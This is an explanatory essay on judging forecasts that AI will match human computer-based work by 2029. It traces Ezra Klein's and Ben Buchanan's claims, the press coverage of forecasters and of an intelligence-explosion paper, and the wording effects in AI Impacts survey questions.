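# Expert forecasts that AI will match human computer-based work by about 2029, and how to weigh them

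## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a term for AI of broadly human-level ability. People who use the term disagree about what would qualify as AGI and when anyone will build it. In early 2025, the view that it would arrive within a few years spread from technology circles to the general press. On 4 March 2025, Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at *The New York Times*, released an episode of The Ezra Klein Show titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. He said that over the previous couple of months, person after person from AI laboratories and government had independently told him that AGI was about to arrive. Journalists and officials have often repeated the same claim since, that the people closest to the technology expect AGI very soon.

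Klein took his callers to mean AI that can do "basically anything a human being can do behind a computer", and do it better than most people. They had long believed such systems were five to 15 years away, but now expected them in two to three years, during Donald Trump's second term. Klein said they changed their forecast because of the products their companies were releasing and what they saw at work.

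Klein thought they were right. He had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI product that compiles research reports, about the tension between the American constitutional system and polarised national parties. It produced a report in minutes, which he judged to be at least as good as the median of what his research teams could produce in days. That experience explains why the callers found him receptive. He knows this line of work well, but one editor's assessment of one task is weak evidence about computer work in general.

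The claim's dates are imprecise. Two to three years from March 2025 is between March 2027 and March 2028, but Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, which allows about ten more months. As of October 2026, neither deadline has passed. In his opening, Klein gave no probability for the forecast and did not say how many people had called. He also defined AGI slightly differently in The Ezra Klein Show's written description of the episode, as a system that beats humans at almost any cognitive task. Within days, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry's forecasts, wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had spoken "with too much certainty", though he agreed that AGI will matter a lot when it comes.

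### What Ben Buchanan claimed

Klein's guest was Ben Buchanan, President Joe Biden's former White House special adviser for AI. Buchanan worked in the Biden White House for all four years, including a period as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Ben Buchanan*. As special adviser, he coordinated the administration's actions on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. He was a professor at Georgetown University before joining the government and has since taught at Johns Hopkins.

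Klein told listeners that he had invited Buchanan partly because no AI laboratory was paying him. On 30 May 2025, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Buchanan was an adviser to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had been working for it on safety and other issues. Albergotti gave no starting date, so his report does not contradict what Klein said in March, but anyone who cites Buchanan as an outsider needs to give the date to which that description applies.

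His forecast was also milder than the episode's title. He expected "extraordinarily capable" systems in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency", and somewhat reluctantly accepted the term AGI for them. He gave what he called a canonical definition of AGI, a system capable of almost any cognitive task a human can do, but said "I don't know that we'll quite see that in the next four years". He did expect something like it, with remarkable breadth and, in some cases, more than human ability. When Klein suggested systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed and added "or key parts" of such jobs.

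That amendment matters because a system that drafts a lawyer's briefs has taken over a key part of the job, but the firm may still need the lawyer. So Buchanan can be entirely right by January 2029 while Klein's opening description is still false. "Quite likely" is also imprecise, since one listener will take it to mean 60% and another 90%.

Buchanan pointed to trend lines that had looked very clear to him from inside the White House. He also recalled AI companies repeatedly telling him there that the technology was coming much sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready. So part of what he knew came from the same sort of people as Klein's other callers. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said he had become convinced between 2018 and 2020 that AI would matter for international affairs, because of the "scaling laws", the regularities by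 which AI models improve as developers use more computing power to train them. He thought those regularities had held in the five years since. This is a respectable basis for a forecast, but it rests on public trends that anyone can check, while the phrase "the government knows" suggests something more secret.

Other people's summaries of Buchanan differ in date and wording. Ten days after the episode, Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, paraphrased him as believing that "transformative AI" was likely before the end of the decade, which is later than the end of Trump's term. The publisher's description of Buchanan and Collins's *The Bitter Struggle* (2026), a book due in November, again refers to systems that outperform humans at virtually every cognitive task, but gives their arrival only as "soon".

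### What a date in a forecast means

A *probability forecast* gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 30% chance that a company releases a new model before Christmas. A single outcome rarely proves such a forecast right or wrong, but one can check a forecaster's calibration over many forecasts. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen.

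A low probability can still be a reason to act, but people often confuse thinking an event is likely enough to act on with expecting it to happen. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a discussion of the Klein episode on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter was very sceptical of the laboratories' statements but held that anyone who puts less than 10% on artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2028 is poorly calibrated. The commenter thinks the chance is large enough to demand decisive action, but does not expect superintelligence by then. A journalist who counted them among the people who "say it's coming" would have misread them.

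A full forecast of when an event might happen is a curve, F(t), which gives the probability that the event will have happened by the end of year t. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2029 has also happened by 2035. A person's *median forecast* is the year in which their curve reaches 50%. If Anna gives the event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2031 and 80% by the end of 2045, her median is 2031. Someone who thinks the event will probably never happen has no median, because their curve never reaches 50%.

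The median is only one point on the curve. A person whose median falls in or before 2029 gives at least a 50% chance that the event happens by the end of 2029, but that chance could be 51% or 99%. Readers therefore also need to know the *spread*, usually reported as a range that holds most of the person's probability. Suppose two people both have a median of 2029. The first gives a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2032, and would be quite surprised to reach 2033 without the event. The second also gives 10% by the end of 2027 but does not reach 90% until 2060. The second person would find it unsurprising to reach 2033 without the event, and would have no reason to abandon the forecast.

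The word "expect" is also ambiguous. Some people, when asked when they expect AGI, name the single year they think most likely, which can fall well before their median. For example, someone might give 2% to 2026, 9% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 11% to 2029 and smaller amounts to every year after that. Their most likely year is 2028, but they give only a 34% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029, so their median is later. Klein reported that his callers "believe it's coming" within two to three years, which could refer to a most likely year, a median or near certainty.

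A group also has a median, which is the middle answer of its members. If three people have medians of 2028, 2031 and 2060, the group's median is 2031. It would still be 2031 if the third person's median were 2200. The group median is therefore robust to one extreme answer, but it doesn't show how far apart the members are.

People collect forecasts in several ways. In a *survey*, researchers put the same written questions to a defined population. They might email everyone who published at a certain conference last year and report the answers of the 15% who reply. For an *expert panel*, organisers choose a smaller group, perhaps 60 economists and computer scientists, and question the same people every few months, often asking for written reasons. On a *forecasting platform* such as Metaculus, registered users enter probabilities and revise them whenever they like. The site combines the entries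 and scores users once the outcome is known. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts, such as a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. If it sells for 35 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to gain 15 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, so the price serves as a rough probability. Platforms and markets both depend on *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide whether the event has happened.

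Klein's evidence is instead an *informal consensus*, meaning agreement that someone infers from conversations, public statements or unsystematic polls, with no defined population and no common question. Such a consensus can be correct, and it can reflect a change in opinion months before a survey does, but nobody can compute a median or a spread from it. Large surveys of AI researchers have mostly given later dates, though their organisers defined the events differently.

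### "Most experts expect it by 2029"

Suppose a reporter talks to five forecasters, all invented here, who have the same precisely defined event in mind.

| Forecaster | Probability by the end of 2029 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 2028 |
| Bashir | 55% | 2029 |
| Carla | 55% | 2029 |
| Dmitri | 15% | 2045 |
| Esther | 5% | 2070 |

Three of the five experts have medians in or before 2029, so "Most experts expect it by 2029" and "the median forecast is 2029" are both fair reports of their medians. Yet the average of their five probabilities is 38%. A reader who has no reason to trust one expert over another, and so weights their probabilities equally, should conclude that the event probably won't happen by the deadline.

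This happens because counting medians treats each forecast as a yes-or-no vote and ignores how confident the forecaster is. Anna, Bashir and Carla each count as a yes with probabilities only a few percentage points above one half, while Dmitri and Esther each count as a no with probabilities far below it.

The error can also run the other way. If the five probabilities were 95%, 90%, 45%, 45% and 40%, only two of the five experts would have medians by 2029. A reporter could truthfully write that most experts do not expect the event by then, even though the average probability would be 63%.

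If a share s of a group have median forecasts in or before 2029, that share only sets limits on the group's average probability that AI will meet the deadline. Each of those people gives the deadline a probability of at least 50%, and everyone else gives it less than 50%, so the average must lie between s/2 and (1 + s)/2. For three people in five, that means anything from 30% to 80%. Klein remarked that virtually everybody who works in the area was trying to tell the public that this is coming. Even if we generously read "virtually everybody" as 90% of some group with medians in the window, the average could be anything from 45% to 95%. These limits describe only what the group's members think, so they don't help us judge whether the group deserves belief.

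### The event and the date

Testing the claim requires a specific event and a deadline. The *reference event* is the existence of an AI system that can do nearly all tasks in nearly all jobs done entirely at a computer, as well as a competent professional and at comparable cost. The deadline is 31 December 2029.

Translators, payroll clerks and most software developers have jobs of this kind. Nurses and electricians do not, and neither does an architect who has to walk around building sites. The wording stays close to Klein's, with two changes that make the event harder to reach. First, Klein compared AI with most human beings, but the comparison here is with a competent professional, which is the comparison an employer would make. Most people cannot draft a commercial lease at all, so doing it better than they can is a low bar. Second, the wording here includes cost, which Klein left out,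 because a system that does a clerk's work for ten times a clerk's salary would change little. The date is more lenient than Klein's, by about 11 months if his is taken to be the end of Trump's term.

The reference event concerns what a system can do, whether or not firms have adopted it. Buchanan expected AI to hit certain firms and parts of the economy first. If he is right, the event could happen while employment figures for most office jobs still look normal.

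Before believing a claim like Klein's, a reader has to answer several questions. Who said it first, and in what words? Did the people behind it all mean the same event, and was that the reference event or an easier one? Did they form their views independently, and what do they gain if others believe them? What dates do researchers, panellists, platform users and traders give in answer to written questions? How accurate were earlier forecasts by such people? How much computer-based work can AI systems do today, and how fast is that share growing? Given those answers, how probable is the reference event by 31 December 2029, and how wide a range should the reader put around that estimate?

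## Tracing a reported consensus back to its sources

Most people who hear that insiders expect AGI by 2029 hear it third-hand, perhaps from an article about a podcast that recounted phone calls. Before weighing the claim, they should find the earliest statement they can, such as a transcript, a paper or a post by the forecaster. They should note who spoke, when, about what event and with what probability, and mark anything they can't find as "unknown". They should record what the reporter added separately, because a paraphrase or a sentence of agreement is easily mistaken for part of the forecast.

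For Klein's report, the entries look like this:

| | Klein's callers | Ben Buchanan |
|---|---|---|
| Who | People from AI laboratories and government; names and number unknown | Biden's former AI adviser |
| When | Over a couple of months before 4 March 2025 | In the episode of 4 March 2025 |
| Event | AI that can do basically anything a person can do behind a computer | "Something like" AGI |
| Probability | Unknown | "Quite likely" during Trump's term |
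| What Klein added | His own agreement, and the remark that the callers were independent | The suggestion that such systems can replace people in demanding jobs |

People who repeat the claim usually have the callers in mind, but a reader can check only Buchanan's words against a transcript.

### Klein's wording in its different versions

In the transcript of *The Ezra Klein Show*, Klein describes people from AI laboratories and government approaching him "independent of each other". His printed introduction in *The New York Times* is almost the same but omits those four words. The omission matters because a forecast that ten people each worked out is much better supported than one that ten people heard from the same colleague. Klein could know that these people had not contacted him as a group, but he could hardly know whether they had studied the same charts or talked to each other beforehand.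 It is therefore safer to follow the printed version and treat their independence as unknown.

The sources also vary. In the episode's written description, Klein lists people who work in the laboratories, "researchers who follow their work" and "former White House officials". The word "former" matters because Biden's staff had left office on 20 January 2025, before Buchanan called Klein. Anyone who sees only the headline, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, will think that the current government knows this, but the episode offers forecasts by people who used to work there. In the LessWrong discussion *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, one reader pointed out that the report concerned the previous administration, and another thought "the government" too large and incoherent to know anything so complicated.

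Retellings moved further from the transcript. According to Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, Buchanan said that the government was actively preparing for systems that can handle virtually any cognitive task, and thought they would probably arrive during Trump's second term. He no longer worked for the government, and he gave that date for something like AGI, but the summary applied it to the full definition.

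Critics make such slips too. Marcus praised Buchanan for resisting Klein's certainty about dates, and quoted his call for "intellectual humility" with an ellipsis in place of the next sentence. In that sentence, which appears in the printed interview excerpted in the LessWrong discussion, Buchanan said that one has to understand what one is doing and why before taking a policy action. He was calling for humility about what governments should do, and still held that the lines on the graph show the technology coming pretty soon. Klein made this point to Marcus by email, and Marcus added a note to his essay conceding that Klein may well be right.

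### What a reader loses when sources have no names

"Person after person" could mean six people or sixty. Names would also reveal overlap among Klein's callers and between them and other journalists' sources. Marcus listed three more *Times* figures who seemed to him to believe AGI was imminent: the podcasters Kevin Roose and Casey Newton and the columnist Thomas Friedman. If Klein and these three had each relied on a dozen unnamed insiders, readers couldn't tell whether the newspaper had heard from 48 people or from the same 12 four times. Even a full list of names wouldn't show how many of those people had reached their view independently.

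Klein's account also leaves out disagreement. He said the message came from virtually everybody who works in the area, and he quoted no one who rejected it. Marcus, who had been a guest on the show two years earlier, put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero and thought many old-school AI researchers would call the idea ridiculous. Klein's remark could still be accurate if "the area" means the staff of a few leading laboratories, but then it is weak evidence of what the wider field thinks.

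It is even harder to account for the people who never called. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 200 people in a field of 1,000 think AGI is imminent. They have an urgent reason to call a columnist, and one in ten does. The other 800 have no such reason, and only one in 200 of them calls. The columnist hears from 24 people, and 20 of them (83%) say AGI is imminent, though only 20% of the field believes it. Every caller could be honest and well informed. Nothing shows that Klein's callers were this unrepresentative, but nobody can rule it out from the phone calls alone.

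### Daniel Kokotajlo and 2034

Claims attributed to a named source are more reliable, though not always. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on 12 October 2026, reported that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss dated the revision to January but presented it as news ("Now he's moved it"). Later in the article, Voss gave "around 2034" as Kokotajlo's date for superintelligence, a more demanding milestone than AGI.

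An older press report contradicted the headline. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* covered a model that the AI Futures Project had released at the end of December 2025, and gave 2034 as the model's date for superintelligence. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's own forecast as "around 2030".

The best source is AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the group wrote early in 2026 because it thought several newspapers had misreported its forecasts. The group defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 until January 2025, and 2028 by the time *AI 2027* came out. In August 2025 he moved it to the end of 2029, in November to 2030, and in January 2026 to December 2030. His median therefore slipped by about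 two and a half years after publication, while Voss reported a slip of seven years.

The group says the confusion arose when *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the default run on the new model's website and took the result for Kokotajlo's view. A most likely year is not a median, and the default run used the settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, whose own median for AGI was January 2035. The group is an interested party, but it quotes dated public statements that anyone can look up, and it admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

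In a smaller error, *The Independent* presented Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario as his explanation of the December model. The AI Futures Project dates that remark to November, before the model came out.

By October 2026 the story was more seriously out of date. The group had moved its forecast dates earlier in April, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again. A reader who took Voss's article as a sign that prominent forecasters were moving to later dates would have been wrong about both the date and the direction of the latest changes.

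### The intelligence explosion paper in the press

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Journalists picked up two of the paper's figures in particular.

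Chan and colleagues wrote that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), in The Next Web, kept "some tentative extrapolations" and softened "will" to "could". *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, attributed the date to projections cited in the study but dropped both "some" and "tentative". *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), in the South Korean outlet iNews24, strayed furthest from the original, reporting that the researchers thought AI could automate most such projects within two years. Chan and colleagues gave no probability, so "tentative" was the only sign of how confident they were in the date. Without it, readers could mistake a cautious extrapolation for the settled opinion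 of 22 eminent people.

The other figure, five weeks, depends on several conditions. Chan and colleagues use a quantity r to describe whether a growing workforce of AI researchers can more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, and estimates from historical data put it between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If AI had fully automated AI research, r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

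*Exame* kept the condition that nothing gets in the way but didn't mention that the year and a half starts only after full automation, so readers could easily count from the publication date and arrive at March 2028. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, by 董 on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, put the five weeks in the headline without the conditions and presented the work as Hinton's, though the summary underneath mentioned full automation.

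Olson (2026) opened the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* by writing that models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. Later, under the label "Reality check", he added that Chan and colleagues consider this far from certain. The second statement is the accurate one, because Chan and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

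*Exame* also described the authors as 22 people from companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On the paper's title page, only four of the 22 list one of those companies, and Stan noted that all of them wrote in a personal capacity. She added, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that Dawn Song of Berkeley is also a vice president at Meta. *Exame*'s description makes a paper written mostly by academics and policy researchers look like evidence of what people inside the AI companies think.

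Several other outlets based their reports on other news coverage. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) and HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* both relay *The Guardian*. HotNews.ro also mentions that Yann LeCun, whom the press often groups with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the paper. *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, takes the paper's caveats from Axios, though the paper is public.

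Later accounts left out some of those caveats. Chan and colleagues named diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. Olson's list omits limited data, and InfoCom's omits both limited data and long training runs. A search would turn up all eight of these articles, in seven languages, but they all trace back to one paper.

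That paper isn't about the reference event either. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may automate AI research before most other work, because AI research is digital and has clear measures of success. Even if AI could run months-long research projects by mid-2028, it might still be unable at the end of 2029 to do much of the work of accountants, translators and paralegals.

### Wrong years and wrong experts

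Sometimes the reported number is wrong. An article on TechBullion says that a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2040, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's figure was 2047. The article also opens by giving 2033 as the current "median expert estimate" for AGI. That date comes from Metaculus, which anyone can join, so "expert" better describes the researchers in the survey. The error makes their forecast appear seven years later than the Metaculus one instead of 14.

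According to its full headline, ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* explains why Stanford researchers believe AGI is only three years away, but the article attributes no such forecast to anyone at Stanford. It reports that academic researchers give a 50% chance of AGI between 2040 and 2050.

Most of the errors in these retellings belong to one of four types, and each calls for a different check.

| Error | Example | What to check |
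|---|---|---|
| Stale date | Voss presents a forecast from January as news in October | When the forecaster made the statement, and whether a later one exists |
| Swapped milestone | A date for superintelligence becomes a date for AGI | The definition next to the date in the original |
| Dropped probability | "Tentative extrapolations" become what researchers think | The hedges and conditions in the original sentence |
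| Headline stronger than text | Stanford researchers appear only in the headline | Who makes the forecast in the body of the article |

### Where exaggeration starts

Research on health news suggests that some of the exaggeration begins before journalists write their stories. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper.

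They found that 40% of the press releases exaggerated the advice to readers, 33% exaggerated claims about cause and effect, and 36% exaggerated what animal research implied for humans. News stories mostly followed the press release. When a release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. For causal claims the figures were 81% and 18%, and for inferences from animals to humans they were 86% and 10%.

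The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some topics may tempt both university press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The percentages shouldn't be applied to AI forecasts, since they come from British health research in a single year and concern other kinds of claim. Many AI forecasters also publish on their own websites without going through a university press office.

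Comparing a source's own summary with its full text is still useful. Chan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that AI is "on track to automate most AI R&D work within a few years". In the body of the paper, they expect only "much more substantial automation" over that period and say that people should take full automation seriously. A journalist who relied on the abstract would report the stronger claim in good faith. The AI Futures Project put 2027 in the title of its scenario even though Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. It later complained, fairly, that newspapers made it sound confident about 2027, but the title probably contributed to that impression.

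The errors also go in both directions. TechBullion reported a date for AGI seven years earlier than the surveyed researchers', while Voss reported one for Kokotajlo about three years later than his actual median in January. So readers can't correct for bad reporting by adding a few years to press dates.

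## Fixing exactly what is predicted

Even the original wording of a forecast may not make clear what would make it true. Suppose that at the end of 2029 a company sells an AI system that prepares a small firm's monthly accounts. The system gets them right nine times out of ten, works about as well as a trainee bookkeeper, costs twice a bookkeeper's wage and can't phone a supplier about a missing invoice. Two people who had predicted that AI would "match human computer-based work" by then could disagree about whether this system proved them right.

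### Six choices hidden in one phrase

The phrase leaves at least six things open: which tasks count, what share of them AI must be able to do, which human it has to match, how reliably, at what cost, and whether the system only has to exist or people must be using it.

One way to specify the tasks is to use a list. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, equates the tasks with those in O\*NET, a database of what workers in current occupations do. A fixed list keeps the definition from changing, but this one is too broad for a claim about computer work because it covers plumbers and nurses as well as clerks.

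The share of work that AI can do may differ greatly depending on whether we count tasks or whole jobs. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks in every office job but not the other 10%, which might mean calming an angry client in one job and signing off the accounts in another. AI can then do 90% of office work if we count tasks, but none of it if we count whole jobs.

The human standard is just as ambiguous. An early survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as "a typical human". For surgery, that could mean a typical surgeon or a typical person. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a stricter definition for their survey and warned that surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

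Most forecasts don't specify how reliable the AI must be. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. This gives only limited support to the 2029 forecast, because the projection is for work of "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than a competent professional's, and covers only tasks that language models can attempt. Errors also accumulate across tasks. If a project consists of ten tasks, AI succeeds at each one 90% of the time and the failures are independent, it will complete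 the whole project without a failure only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). At 99% per task, the figure is 90%.

An AI system may be able to do a job years before it can do it at a price employers would pay, and it may exist before anyone can buy it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI attributed the proof to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model it had just released. A forecast that a system will exist could therefore come true inside a laboratory well before a forecast that it will be on sale, and even longer before a forecast that most firms will use it.

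### Four definitions side by side

Klein gave his definition in passing on a podcast. Three other definitions come from people who were collecting forecasts and needed a written definition. Nikola Jurkovic, then an intern at METR, polled the staff of that organisation, which researches how long a task AI systems can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the definition the Institute gave its standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in a series of surveys run by the research group AI Impacts.

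| Definition | Work, and share of it | Human to match | Cost limit | Exists or in use | Against the reference event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference event | Nearly all tasks of nearly all jobs done wholly at a computer | Competent professional | Comparable to the human's | Exists | – |
| Klein's gloss | Basically anything a person can do behind a computer | Better than most people | None | Exists | Easier |
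| METR staff poll | 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023 | Not stated | None | "Automatable" | Similar or easier |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the human's | On sale | Mostly stricter |
| HLMI | Every task, including physical ones | Better than human workers | Below the human's | Feasible | Stricter |

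None of the four sets a level of reliability.

HLMI doesn't require anyone to have built the machines yet, but on every other point it is stricter than the reference event. It includes physical work and exempts only tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. By the time HLMI systems exist, the reference event will almost certainly have happened. A consistent forecaster should therefore date the reference event no later than working HLMI systems, and could date it much earlier, so a late date for HLMI doesn't refute Klein.

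The Institute's event looks harder to achieve overall than the reference event, though neither guarantees the other. It requires outperforming nine in ten professionals, a much higher bar than matching a competent one, and "every mainly non-physical occupation" includes people who spend their days in meetings and classrooms. But it allows higher costs, so a system that costs four times as much as the professional meets the Institute's definition and fails the reference event.

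The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so each answer combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about other panellists. The two are easy to confuse. In an earlier question, the average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a "rapid" progress scenario. The Institute reported this as the probability of that scenario, then changed its wording after a critic objected in the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick a scenario expects most of the panel to reject it, which is very different from giving the scenario a 23% chance.

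The METR poll comes closest to the reference event. It asks about jobs as of a fixed date, which is useful because jobs change. If AI takes over half of a translator's tasks, the translator's job in 2029 will consist of whatever AI couldn't do, so an undated definition would keep getting harder to meet. But the poll didn't define "automatable". In the discussion under Jurkovic's post, one reader objected that people have very different views of how hard remote jobs are, and that some think many of these jobs are basically worthless and AI could already do them. Two employees could therefore expect the same AI systems and still give different years.

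### One forecaster, several dates

Farah, an invented forecaster, has a single view of how AI will progress. She thinks about the share of tasks in computer-based jobs that AI can do as well as a professional and at comparable cost. She expects that share to reach 50% at the end of 2027. From then on, she expects the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't do to double every year. If s is the share t years after the end of 2027, then

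s / (1 − s) = 2ᵗ, and so t = log₂[s / (1 − s)].

At 90% the ratio is 9, which takes 3.2 years to reach. At 99% it is 99, which takes 6.6 years.

| Share of tasks required | Farah's date |
|---|---|
| 50% | End of 2027 |
| 90% | Early 2031 |
| 99% | Mid-2034 |

The forecaster will say 2027 if asked when AI will do "most" computer work, and 2034 if asked about "virtually all" of it. Both dates accurately report the same forecast, in which she expects AI's share of the work to be 80% at the end of 2029.

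"Nearly all" in the reference event has the same weakness. If it means 95%, the METR poll's figure for jobs, then Farah's date is early 2032. Anyone who uses the reference event should state a percentage, and 95% is reasonable.

The wording matters more to people who expect slower progress. If Farah's ratio doubled every two years, the time between 50% and 99% would grow from about seven years to 13. Someone who expects a sudden leap, perhaps because they think AI will soon improve itself, would give almost the same year for all three thresholds. This may be why people who expect AGI very soon are often impatient with arguments about how to define it.

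### Every task or every occupation

The AI Impacts surveys provide the best evidence that a question's wording changes the dates forecasters give, because their organisers assign questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question, while 774 answered one about full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat workers at every task should also beat them at every occupation. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the HLMI group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, while the FAOL group's gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

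With groups this large, the random split is very unlikely to have put the optimists on one side, so something in the questions must have caused most of the difference. The gap has also appeared in every survey. Grace and colleagues reported 45 and 122 years for the 2016 survey. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reported the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026.

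| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates at which the chance reaches 10% are more relevant to a claim about 2029. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, gives these dates as 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. A writer could therefore truthfully report that researchers gave machines at least a 10% chance of outdoing people at everything by 2029, or less than a 10% chance, depending on whether they used the HLMI or FAOL question.

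Grace and her co-authors say they don't know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports the same about the latest survey. They do offer several possible explanations.

Respondents may have read FAOL as requiring firms to adopt the machines, despite the instruction. They had little reason to, since AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that the questionnaire repeated the instruction just before the FAOL question. But even a specialist review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), wrongly describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

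Another possibility is that "occupations" made people think of physical work and "tasks" didn't. There is weak evidence against this from the 2023 respondents, who also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Most did not name a manual trade. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

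Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who thought a disruption likely would give later dates for FAOL. This is implausible as the whole explanation for the later FAOL dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that respondents who estimated the chance within ten years gave averages of 18% for HLMI and 6% for FAOL. If the two events are the same and only the assumption separates them, the chance of no disruption can be at most about 6/18, or one third. Researchers would have to think a major disruption to science within ten years was about twice as likely as not.

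The most promising explanation for the gap is that thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they had named themselves as late to be automated. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median answer for a 50% chance was 100 years for the occupation they had named and 90 years for FAOL. Many people may have repeated the date they had just given for the hardest job they could think of. The gap also appears with a single occupation. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, respondents educated in Europe, North America and Asia put the automation of AI researchers' work between 80 and 124 years away, while the overall forecast for HLMI, which includes every task an AI researcher does, was 45 years.

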